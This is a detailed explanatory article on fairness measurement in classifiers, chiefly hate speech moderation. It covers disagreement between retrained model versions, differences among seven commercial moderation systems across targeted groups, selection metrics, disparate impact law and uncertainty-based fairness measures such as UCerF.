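A text counts as disputed if even one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest. On a typical disputed text, five versions (about 14%) did. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they compare the 34.2% of texts that were disputed to a judge who decides a third of all cases by tossing a coin. That percentage would also probably rise if the researchers trained more versions, while the average disagreement between two versions would not tend to. The average is the better guide to what happens when a developer replaces one version with another.

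The classifiers were also fairly weak. The reference model's accuracy was 83% on ToxiGen but only 58% to 68% on the other three datasets. Better models might have fewer borderline cases and disagree less, but even on ToxiGen, the 35 versions disagreed on 29% of the texts.

The share of disputed texts varied by the group targeted. For the versions trained on ToxiGen, it was 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and about 30% for speech against women or men. For the versions trained on Jigsaw data, it was more than twice as high for racist speech as for speech against women or men. The size of these differences is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for statements about women or men.

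When versions of a model disagree about more of a group's texts, that group's treatment depends more on which version the developer deploys, but each version does not necessarily make more errors about the group. Some of the disputed texts are hard for people too, as the versions disagreed more often when human annotators had also disagreed. However, the versions sometimes disagreed even when every annotator had given the same label.

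### When the training data change

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, changed the training data instead of the seed. They drew 101 random samples from the same training set, trained a model on each and compared the models' answers about each person in the test set. They call the probability that two of these models agree about a person "self-consistency". If B₀ models answer no and B₁ answer yes, out of B models in total, it is:

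self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The result is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. If 81 models predict yes and 20 predict no, it is 0.68.

One experiment used the COMPAS records to train new models that predict reoffending. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test set, which means that roughly a fifth or more of the models predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter of people, the models were split almost evenly, so the prediction depended on which sample the developer used for training. This uncertainty affected the racial groups almost equally. On another common dataset, used to predict income, the predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

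Individual models had very different error rates for each group, but the differences mostly averaged out across models. The average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people was 2.1 percentage points across the COMPAS models. Cooper and colleagues found near-equality between groups on almost all the benchmark tasks they examined. They conclude that studies that test only a few models can report large gaps that another round of training would not reproduce.

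That result is less reassuring for people subject to a single model. If one model disadvantages women and the next disadvantages men, the average gap may be zero, but the developer deploys only one of them. A small average gap means that the training process does not consistently favour one group, but it is weak evidence that the deployed model treats both groups equally.

Cooper and colleagues recommend combining the models by majority vote and giving no answer when self-consistency is too low. On the income data, with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, this reduced the gap in false negatives between men and women from 6.3 to 4.1 points. But it gave no answer for many people, particularly men, and the error rate on those cases would have been close to 40%. As with Haiku's refusals, part of the improvement came from not counting difficult cases. On home loan data from New York, the same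 method increased an already small gap between Hispanic and other applicants from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, and evidence that adding more criteria for choosing a model does not remove it. Combining models may still help, since Cooper and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which ensembles of neural networks treated groups more equally.

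### Seven moderation systems

Companies also make different decisions about training data, thresholds and what counts as hate speech. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) measured how much seven systems differ. The study tested dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Google's Perspective.

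The test used more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. Of these, 958,500 were meant to be hateful, with 7,668 for each of 125 groups. These sentences began with "all" or "some", named a group and added a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call to action. The groups included religions, ethnic groups, genders, political camps, occupations and people with particular interests. Some were named with slurs. The test was identity-controlled because every group appeared in the same sentences.

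Each system gave every sentence a score, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The size of the disagreement depended on the group. These are the highest and lowest average scores for four of the groups:

| Group named in the sentence | Highest average | Lowest average | Difference |
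|---|---|---|---|
| Woke people | 0.943 (Mistral's service) | 0.417 (OpenAI's service) | 0.526 |
| Christians | 0.970 (Mistral's service) | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) | 0.382 |
| Asians | 0.999 (Mistral's service) | 0.627 (Perspective) | 0.372 |
| Black people, named with the most severe slur | 1.000 (Mistral's service and Claude) | 0.810 (Perspective) | 0.190 |

The seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems' scores were most similar for sentences with certain slurs. Across all seven systems, average scores were highest for hostility based on sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769), and lower for education (0.557), political ideology (0.557) and interest groups (0.500).

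The systems rank in a different order by average score depending on the group, so strictness alone doesn't explain their differences. OpenAI's moderation service gave the lowest average score of any system for sentences about woke people, but one of the highest, 0.814, for the same sentences about Christians.

The wording of the instructions is unlikely to explain why the language models disagree. The researchers tried ten versions of the instructions on 1,000 sentences. Each model's answers hardly changed, and the models still disagreed with each other.

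Scores from different systems are not strictly comparable. The general language models rated sentences from 1 to 10, while Perspective measures toxicity, which the researchers treated as a measure of hate. Companies also set different thresholds for flagging a text. Fasching and Lelkes infer from the results that OpenAI's service uses a threshold of about 0.40 and Mistral's about 0.63. The average score of 0.417 for sentences about woke people is just above OpenAI's threshold, and the gap of 0.526 in scores does not translate directly into a gap in decisions.

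The general language models had no fixed threshold. Mistral Large started flagging sentences about Christians at a score of around 0.4 and sentences about Asians at around 0.5. For sentences with slurs for Black people, the threshold was above 0.6, but this result is less certain because the model often refused to score sentences containing slurs. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence with certain slurs, whatever score they gave it.

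The systems also scored positive sentences differently. Most gave positive statements without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Praise for white nationalists scored above 0.99 on Mistral's service and 0.02 on OpenAI's. When a sentence praised Black people but named them with a slur, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142.

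These results don't show which system is wrong, because platforms have different rules. A platform that protects people only for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity might reasonably leave up an insult to woke people, while one that bans all degrading language would remove it. Fasching and Lelkes report no accuracy or F1, so their study does not establish that the seven systems perform equally well. It does show that a platform's choice of supplier affects some groups much more than others. The four general language models they tested date from 2024, and their template sentences are simpler than most real posts.

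### How the selection score can favour a group

The score developers use to compare versions of a model can lead them to choose one that works better for a particular group. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* explains how this can happen with the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises most when a model corrects mistakes among the cases it rates as most likely to be positive. A group with a higher base rate usually has more of those cases, so improvements for that group tend to raise the score more. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), by contrast, rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking the model corrects a mistake.

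Researchers simulated repeated model selection with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%. At each of 25 steps, they made 15 random changes to the ranking of cases and kept the one with the best overall score. When they selected by AUC, the ranking improved for both groups. When they selected by the area under the precision-recall curve, the ranking improved for the group with the higher base rate and worsened for the other.

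The effect was mild on four real datasets, where base rates differed less between groups. The effect was mixed where this difference was small, and it grew as the difference increased. The proof assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, and it covers the extreme case in which that rate approaches zero.

The researchers leave scores that depend on a single threshold, such as F1, to future work, but the formula for F1 partly shows whether the same applies to it. At a fixed threshold, correcting a miss raises pooled F1 by the same amount whichever group the text describes and however high the model scored it. The same is true of correcting a false alarm. F1 therefore lacks the specific mechanism that makes the precision-recall area favour one group.

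Base rates still matter because they determine how many errors of each kind can be corrected. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 texts have base rates of 50% and 10%, and both have a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Pooled F1 is 0.79. The table shows how pooled F1 changes after the same improvement in either group.

| Improvement | Made in the group with a 50% base rate | Made in the group with a 10% base rate |
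|---|---|---|
| Recall rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate falls from 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

A developer who selects models by F1 has more reason to reduce misses in the group with more hateful texts and false alarms in the group with more harmless ones. Selecting by F1 can therefore favour either group, depending on which errors the candidate models avoid.

Using F1 to set the threshold has a more predictable effect. Pooled F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of actual and predicted positives. Flagging one more text that has probability p of being hateful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so for a well-calibrated model the best threshold is half the best achievable F1.

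Suppose the best F1 is 0.84 for one group, 0.60 for another and 0.78 for both together. The best thresholds are then half those values, or 0.42, 0.30 and 0.39. The shared threshold is closer to the first group's because that group has more weight in the pooled score. If the developer uses 0.39 for everyone, the model leaves up texts about the second group with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.39, although flagging them would improve that group's F1. The second group therefore gets more misses and fewer false alarms than it would at a threshold of 0.30.

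### Does the law require the less unequal model?

If several models perform equally well, a developer could use the one that treats groups most alike. In some areas, US law gives developers a reason to look for that model. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine applies to employment under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it also applies to housing.

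In a housing case, the plaintiff must show that a particular policy causes a disparity. The defendant can then show that the policy serves a substantial and legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice could serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) discusses model multiplicity, where many models perform equally well on the same prediction problem. If such models exist, choosing a less discriminatory one may reduce discrimination without losing accuracy. People often assume that this trade-off is unavoidable because they think each problem has one best solution. The paper argues that organisations using algorithms for housing, employment or credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models and use them.

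This duty would not necessarily produce equal error rates. Employment cases often compare the share of each group that gets hired. A common rule of thumb treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. If a company hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 40%. A model could reduce that difference while making more errors about one of the groups.

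Efforts to avoid disparate impact can also create legal risks. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had refused to promote white firefighters because it feared liability over a test that Black and Hispanic candidates had disproportionately failed. The court treated this as intentional discrimination. One reason to treat model selection differently is that a developer who compares models before anyone is assessed doesn't take a promotion away from a particular person. But choosing a model for its effects on racial groups still takes race into account, so opponents could cite the case against it.

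Federal policy has since turned against the doctrine. In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability and to remove the theory from their regulations. The order also revoked earlier presidential actions that recognised this liability. It did not change the statutes or court precedents, which were still in place in late 2026. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue under laws that allow it, but with much less support from federal agencies. Hate speech moderation is outside the areas that Black and colleagues discuss, so the case for choosing a less unequal moderation model is mainly ethical and practical.

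### Would a search find a fairer model?

Searching for a less biased model can work when the differences between models are large and consistent. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax had a far smaller gap for women than Hy4 did, with almost the same balanced accuracy. The intervals around the two gaps do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

Smaller differences are less reliable, especially after a search through many models. For example, suppose that 20 models all miss 20% of hateful texts about group A and 30% of those about group B, a true gap of 10 points. If the test set has 200 hateful texts about group A and 50 about group B, the measured gaps would vary by chance, with a standard error of about 7 points. If these chance errors were independent, the model with the smallest measured gap would typically show a gap of only about 1 point. On new data, its gap would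 be around 10 points.

Models tested on the same texts share some of this error, which makes the problem less severe. But the more models a developer compares, the more likely it is that the chosen model was just lucky. Cooper and colleagues also warn that choosing between a few individual models is unreliable when their results vary this much. A developer can check for luck by measuring the chosen model's gap on data not used in the search.

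A search also fails if every accurate model has the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by the training data, such as when the data contain a misleading pattern that any accurate model would learn. Retraining with new random seeds cannot fix those failures, so the developer would need different data or a different definition of the task.

Developers could also keep several equally accurate classifiers and choose one at random for each decision, as Ali and colleagues propose. They set the probabilities so that, among people on whom the classifiers disagree, error rates are equal across groups. Most of these people have some chance of a favourable result, while everyone else gets the same result whichever classifier is chosen.

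Gomez and colleagues would probably object, because they regard randomness in decisions about speech as a harm even when the result is correct. But chance also affects a fixed model, because the training seed determined how it decides disputed cases, and the same kinds of text get the unfavorable decision every time until the developer retrains it. Random selection spreads that burden, but two people who post the same sentence may get different decisions, which is hard to defend when a platform has to explain a removal.

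## How can a model be equally accurate for two groups yet less sure about one?

Model 1, an invented example, had equal error rates for both groups but was much less confident about one. Retraining adds another kind of uncertainty, because two versions of a model can each be confident and still disagree. Researchers have tried to measure these kinds of uncertainty separately and to use the differences between groups as measures of fairness.

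### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A comment like "typical of you lot" may or may not be hateful depending on who is speaking to whom, and more training examples will not resolve that ambiguity if the model is given only the text. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For example, a model trained on few texts in a particular dialect may be uncertain about a phrase that any speaker of the dialect would find clear.

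A single probability mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so researchers compare the predictions of many versions of the model. These versions can be an ensemble, a set of models trained separately, for instance with different random seeds. They can also come from a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one fixed value, so each random draw of weights gives a new version. Monte Carlo dropout requires less computation and switches off random parts of one network for each prediction.

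If p is the probability that one version gives to "hateful", and p̄ is the average over all versions, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

total = p̄(1 − p̄)

aleatoric = average of p(1 − p) over the versions

epistemic = average of (p − p̄)² over the versions

The two parts always add up to the total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses this split for each category separately. Here it is for three texts and ten versions of a model:

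| Probabilities from the ten versions | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| All ten give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Five give 0.9 and five give 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The last two texts have the same average probability. For one text, all the versions give a probability near 0.5, while for the other, some give a fairly high probability and others a fairly low one.

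Many papers use entropy instead of variance. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when the probabilities are evenly split. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out, the total uncertainty is then the entropy of the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the versions' predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. For the last text in the table, the total is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 bits are epistemic.

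### Fairness as equal uncertainty

In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (2023), Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues proposed calling a model fair if its average uncertainty is the same for each group. This uncertainty can be aleatoric, epistemic or the sum of the two. To compare two groups, they divide one group's average by the other's and treat a ratio more than 0.2 away from 1 as unfair.

They calculate the uncertainty of each prediction with a version of the variance formula that covers any number of categories. P_m is the row of probabilities from version m, P̄ is the average row, and M is the number of versions:

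epistemic = (1/M) Σ (P_m − P̄)ᵀ(P_m − P̄)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ [diag(P_m) − P_mᵀP_m]

Each result is a square table with the variance for each category on its diagonal. The paper does not state how it reduces each table to a single number, but the reported values are consistent with adding up the diagonal. With two categories, that sum is twice what the simpler formula gives, so its maximum is 0.5.

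The paper's main theoretical claim is that two groups can have equal error rates but unequal uncertainty, or the reverse. One example of each is enough to prove this. To find them, Kuzucu and colleagues made three artificial datasets, each with two groups and two categories. They trained a Bayesian neural network on each dataset and drew ten versions of it. The table gives the results for group 0 and then group 1.

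| Dataset | Accuracy | False positive rate | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.4926 / 0.1053 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.1915 / 0.2193 | 0.0011 / 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.3349 / 0.3229 | 0.0002 / 0.0002 |

In dataset 1, the groups have almost the same error rates, but aleatoric uncertainty is 4.68 times as high for group 0 as for group 1. In dataset 2, epistemic uncertainty is 2.75 times as high for group 0. The paper's text gives this ratio as 275, apparently missing a decimal point. In dataset 3, the groups have nearly the same uncertainties, but the model wrongly flags 38% of the negatives in group 0 and only 4% in group 1.

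The claim is correct, and it doesn't need an experiment. Model 1 has equal error rates for the two groups but unequal confidence. A model could also be equally confident but unequally accurate, for example if it gave every answer with 0.8 confidence and was right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other.

The experiment on dataset 1 also reveals a problem with the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". An average uncertainty of 0.4926 means that the model's average confidence for group 0 was at most 0.56, although 95% of its answers were right. Group 0's data are unambiguous. All points in one category have coordinates between 0 and 1, and all points in the other have coordinates between −1 and 0, so the sign alone determines the category. The low confidence more likely came from the model, which had no hidden layers. The confidence of such a simple network grows with a point's distance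 from the boundary between the categories, and group 0's points all lie close to that boundary, while most of group 1's lie much further away. The measured "data uncertainty" was therefore probably a product of the model's simplicity.

### Results on real data

Kuzucu and colleagues then applied the measures to three real datasets. COMPAS contains the reoffending records described earlier. D-Vlog contains features extracted from YouTube videos of people with and without depression. The researchers used an ensemble of five models for D-Vlog. Each ratio below is the uncertainty for the group named first divided by that for the other group.

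| Data and groups | Accuracy | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black / White | 0.70 / 0.68 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| COMPAS, women / men | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS, under 25 / over 45 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 3.36 | 4.35 |
| D-Vlog, women / men, sound and picture | 0.59 / 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D-Vlog, women / men, sound only | 0.63 / 0.75 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| D-Vlog, women / men, picture only | 0.63 / 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

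Accuracy on COMPAS was almost the same for Black and White defendants, but the error rates were very different. The false positive rate was 34% for Black defendants and 10% for White defendants, while the false negative rate was 25% for Black defendants and 66% for White defendants. Comparing these rates would have revealed the difference without any measure of uncertainty.

The reported averages imply that the model's confidence averaged at least 0.77 for Black defendants and at least 0.84 for White defendants, well above its accuracy for both. The model was overconfident about both groups, and probably more so about White defendants, so its lower uncertainty about them was not a sign of better treatment. Making the model surer about Black defendants would have equalised the uncertainties but made its predictions worse.

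The D-Vlog results with sound and picture are a real example of the pattern in dataset 3. The model was 14 percentage points less accurate for women, but both kinds of uncertainty were the same for women and men, so it was perfectly fair by the new measures. With sound alone, the measures did show a gap. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute this gap to the way the dataset's creators cut every video to 596 seconds. Depressed women's videos averaged 71 seconds over that limit, while the other groups' averages were below it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by cutting the men's videos further to see whether the model became less sure about them.

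The third dataset, Adult, is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It had the largest ratios, with epistemic uncertainty 151 times as high for Black people as for White people and 521 times as high for women as for men. These ratios come from dividing one tiny number by another. The values were 0.0001 for women and 0.00000006 for men, both too small to change a prediction. The paper's text also describes the gap as a bias against men, although the higher value is for women, and it reports total uncertainties that are smaller than the aleatoric uncertainties they should include. Given these problems, it is better not to rely on the Adult results.

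### Does an epistemic gap mean that a group needs more data?

These measures are appealing partly because they seem to reveal the cause of a problem as well as its existence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports earlier work in which higher epistemic uncertainty about a group suggests that the group is under-represented in the training data. If so, the remedy should be more data about that group.

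The COMPAS results don't fit well with the idea that a model is less sure about a group when it has less data on that group. Epistemic uncertainty was higher for Black people and for men, who had more records than White people and women. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that the cause was an imbalance between people who reoffended and those who did not. But in their counts, the two outcomes were almost evenly balanced for Black people (52% reoffended) and men (48%), and less balanced for White people (39%) and women (35%).

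Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the definition textbooks often give, which is the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. The proof uses an artificial case in which a hidden coin flip decides the right answer in one region, and all the training data come from another region. The measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic, but more data from the same source would never reduce it, while a single example from the missing region would remove it completely.

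In moderation, the missing region might be a community that uses a certain phrase as a friendly greeting but does not post on the platform that supplied all the training texts. Collecting another million texts from that platform would not help. Young also calculates that if one in 10,000 examples does come from the missing region, a developer needs roughly 10,000 new examples before the uncertainty starts to fall noticeably. Closing an epistemic gap may therefore require data from a different source, but the measure does not show whether it does or whether more data from the same source would be enough.

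Disagreement between versions can also be a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty itself. Young proves that the disagreement depends on the training procedure for two idealised kinds of training. In one, all the versions learn to give the same answer, so the disagreement falls to zero although the uncertainty remains. In the other, the amount of disagreement depends on how widely the developer spread the random starting values. Real training lies somewhere between these extremes, so the proofs give reason for caution but not an estimate of how wrong a typical ensemble is.

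### Can the two kinds be separated in practice?

So far, the formulas have not separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty well. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty in image classifiers. Twelve of them produce a spread of predictions that a formula can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

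Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images may also be rarer in the training data. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of no more than 0.45. They had more success when they replaced the formulas with two unrelated methods, one suited to each kind of uncertainty. The correlation between the two methods' estimates was 0.15.

The group comparisons on COMPAS show a similar pattern. For race, sex and age, the aleatoric and epistemic ratios both indicated higher uncertainty for the same group. Both kinds of uncertainty may really have been higher for those groups, or the formulas may have largely measured the same thing.

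Arithmetic causes part of the overlap. Suppose five versions of a model are each completely certain about a yes-or-no question, so that aleatoric uncertainty is zero. They can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic uncertainty, measured by entropy, can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a given number of versions can produce. They found that the two constrain each other whenever aleatoric uncertainty is low, and that for very confident predictions the aleatoric part must be larger.

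In their experiments with ensembles of image classifiers, the epistemic share of total uncertainty shrank as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest, and rose when the ensemble had more members. This affects comparisons between groups because a model that is more confident about one group will tend to show a smaller epistemic share for that group for purely numerical reasons. The analysis covers the entropy formula, not the variance formula that Kuzucu and colleagues used, but variance has similar gaps in the values it can take. With ten versions of a model that are each fully certain, the epistemic part is either 0 or at least 0.09 on the simple scale.

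Variance may still be the better choice. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* prefers it because the entropy-based measure lacks some properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. It also cites a finding that existing estimators of the entropy-based measure do little better than chance when the data are ambiguous. This weakness would matter for hate speech data, which are often ambiguous. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) relies on the entropy formula but acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated.

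Results also depend on how the versions are made. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared several methods and found that Flipout, a way of drawing weights for a Bayesian network, gave almost no epistemic uncertainty, while ensembles separated the two kinds best. The COMPAS figures may have the same problem. Epistemic uncertainty made up less than 0.3% of the total for Black defendants, so the ten versions' probabilities typically differed from their average by only about 2 percentage points.

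That is hard to reconcile with the retraining experiments on the same records. When Cooper and colleagues varied the training data, the models disagreed substantially about half of the people. The two studies used different kinds of models, and a small shift in probability can reverse a prediction near the threshold. Still, drawing weights from one trained network probably captures only part of the uncertainty in a person's prediction. Training more models doesn't always solve this either. On German Credit, a small loan dataset, Cooper and colleagues' error estimates were still very unstable after they trained 1,001,000 models.

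### Equal stability between groups

Another option is to skip the split and ask only whether retraining changes a model's predictions more for one group than for another. In *On Fairness and Stability*, Khan, Herasymuk and Stoyanovich (2023) use the term "parity in variance" for when the predictions change equally for both groups. They trained 200 versions of a model, each on a random sample of the training data, and compared groups by how much the predicted probabilities varied and how often the answers changed. One test used census data to predict whether people in Georgia had a job. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network were both right about 82% of the time. The random forest was almost equally stable for Black women and White men, but its false positive rate was 12.8 percentage points higher for Black women. The neural network was clearly less stable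 for Black women, but the gap in false positive rates was only 3.2 points. Khan and colleagues suggest that instability can correct unfairness. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the two kinds of model differ in many other ways, but it does show that equal stability doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

### Combining confidence with correctness

None of these measures accounts for whether the model was right. High confidence is good in a correct answer and bad in a wrong one, but a group average treats both alike. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Kuzucu and colleagues' approach in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* and propose UCerF, a measure for language models. UCerF needs only the probabilities from a single model, so it also avoids having to separate two kinds of uncertainty.

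UCerF starts with the model's certainty. If H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits and k is the number of possible answers, then:

perplexity = 2^H

certainty = (k − perplexity) / (k − 1)

Perplexity is roughly the number of answers the model is choosing between. With two options, it is 1 when the model is certain of one answer and 2 when it gives both equal probability. As perplexity rises from 1 to 2, certainty falls from 1 to 0.

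Each answer then gets a position on a scale of desirability, D. A right answer scores its certainty, and a wrong answer scores minus its certainty. The scale therefore runs from −1 for confidently wrong to 1 for confidently right, with unsure answers near 0. For a pair of sentences that differ only in the group they mention:

UCerF = 1 − ½ |D_A − D_B|

The final score is the average over all pairs. A score of 1 means that the model does equally well on both sentences in every pair, and a score of 0 means that it is always certain but right for only one group.

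Wang and colleagues compare UCerF with equalized odds, a common standard that requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the differences in these two rates, so 0 is best. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks the correct one for both groups, assigning it a probability of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B. The equalized odds gap is 0, but certainty is 0.616 for group A and 0.040 for group B, so UCerF is 1 − ½(0.616 − 0.040), or 0.71.

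The table compares this case with four others. The last column shows how much the chance of a right answer would differ between the groups if the model picked its answer at random according to its probabilities, as chatbots often do.

| Group A | Group B | UCerF | Difference if answers are drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.6 | 0.71 | 30 points |
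| Right at 0.6 | Wrong at 0.6 | 0.96 | 20 points |
| Right at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.9 | 0.38 | 80 points |
| Wrong at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 points |

UCerF gives 0.96 to a model that gets group B wrong and 0.71 to one that gets both groups right. If a system always uses the most likely answer, this order is backwards, because only the higher-scoring model makes a mistake. If the system instead samples answers according to its probabilities, the order makes sense, because the gap between the groups is 20 points for the first model and 30 for the second. Wang and colleagues defend their measure partly on these grounds. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on how a system turns probabilities into answers, and a moderation tool with a fixed threshold does not sample them.

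UCerF also counts some differences in confidence much more than others because it measures uncertainty with perplexity. A gap between 0.5 and 0.6 lowers the score by 0.02, while a gap between 0.9 and 0.99 lowers it by 0.16. Wang and colleagues allow other measures of uncertainty in the formula, but scores from different versions would not be comparable.

### The SynthBias test

To test the measure, Wang and colleagues built SynthBias, a set of 31,756 sentences that each mention two occupations and one pronoun. The model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, and human annotators checked that they made sense and judged whether the pronoun was ambiguous. Each sentence appears once with a male pronoun and once with a female one, which makes the test identity-controlled. SynthBias is about ten times the size of WinoBias, an older test of the same kind with 3,168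 sentences.

In one test sentence, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness, and the model must identify who the pronoun refers to. With "her", Falcon-40B gave "nurse" a probability of 83.0% and "physician" 1.7%. With "his", the figures were 38.6% and 37.1%. Both answers were right, so equalized odds would show no difference, even though the model barely favored "nurse" when the pronoun was "his". UCerF, a fairness metric that accounts for uncertainty, was 0.55 for this pair.

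In another sentence, a nurse hands a physician some medical records. The model answered correctly for "him" but wrongly for "her", and UCerF was higher, at 0.80. Wang and colleagues argue that equalized odds exaggerates the bias in this case because the model was unsure both times. A user who relied on the model's top answer would probably disagree, since only this sentence produced a mistake.

The researchers tested ten models on the 17,624 SynthBias sentences that have a clear answer. These are the results for six of the models, with ranks among the ten in brackets.

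| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.645 (10th) | 0.341 (5th) | 0.815 (1st) |
| Falcon-40B | 0.840 (3rd) | 0.253 (2nd) | 0.793 (2nd) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.851 (2nd) | 0.238 (1st) | 0.749 (4th) |
| AmberSafe | 0.707 (7th) | 0.294 (3rd) | 0.736 (6th) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.739 (6th) | 0.389 (8th) | 0.733 (7th) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.799 (5th) | 0.309 (4th) | 0.678 (10th) |

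Among models that looked fair by error rates, Mistral-7B moved the most in rank, falling from fourth to last. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor score to high confidence in wrong answers. This explanation is clearest on WinoBias, where Mistral-7B was the second most certain model and ranked fifth by equalized odds but ninth by UCerF. On SynthBias its average certainty was unremarkable, but it may still have been too sure of its wrong answers.

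The equalized-odds ranks are slightly uncertain because the gaps reported on SynthBias for two other models, both versions of Llama 3, are identical to their accuracy, which is probably a misprint. Without those two, Mistral-7B is still fourth of eight by equalized odds and last by UCerF. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the rankings show how the measure behaves, but not which model to use now.

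The question format also affected UCerF scores, which consistently rose when the researchers offered multiple-choice answers instead of asking the model to continue the sentence. A developer comparing models would have to use the same format for all of them, preferably the one closest to the intended use.

### Equally bad, and equally stereotyped

Pythia-1B was the least accurate of the ten models but came first on UCerF, which follows from the measure's design. Wang and colleagues accept that a model that is unsure and wrong about both groups counts as fair, because it favours neither. A model that is confidently wrong about both groups also scores 1, as the last row of the worked example shows. Measures based on equal error rates or equal uncertainty have the same weakness, because they compare groups with each other and not with an acceptable standard.

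Wang and colleagues suggest multiplying UCerF by accuracy. On SynthBias, this puts Falcon-40B first, with 0.67, and moves Pythia-1B down to fifth of eight. But the product is another overall score. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a UCerF of 0.7 gets the same product as one with an accuracy of 0.7 and a UCerF of 0.9, so a buyer who saw only the product could not tell which model treated the groups less equally.

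The formula has a more serious problem with the other 14,132 SynthBias sentences, in which the pronoun could refer to either person. These sentences have no right answer, so the formula counts every answer as correct, and D equals the certainty. Suppose a model always takes "she" to be the nurse and "he" to be the physician, each with a probability of 0.9. Its certainty is the same for both pronouns, so UCerF is 1, a perfect score, even though the model follows the stereotype every time.

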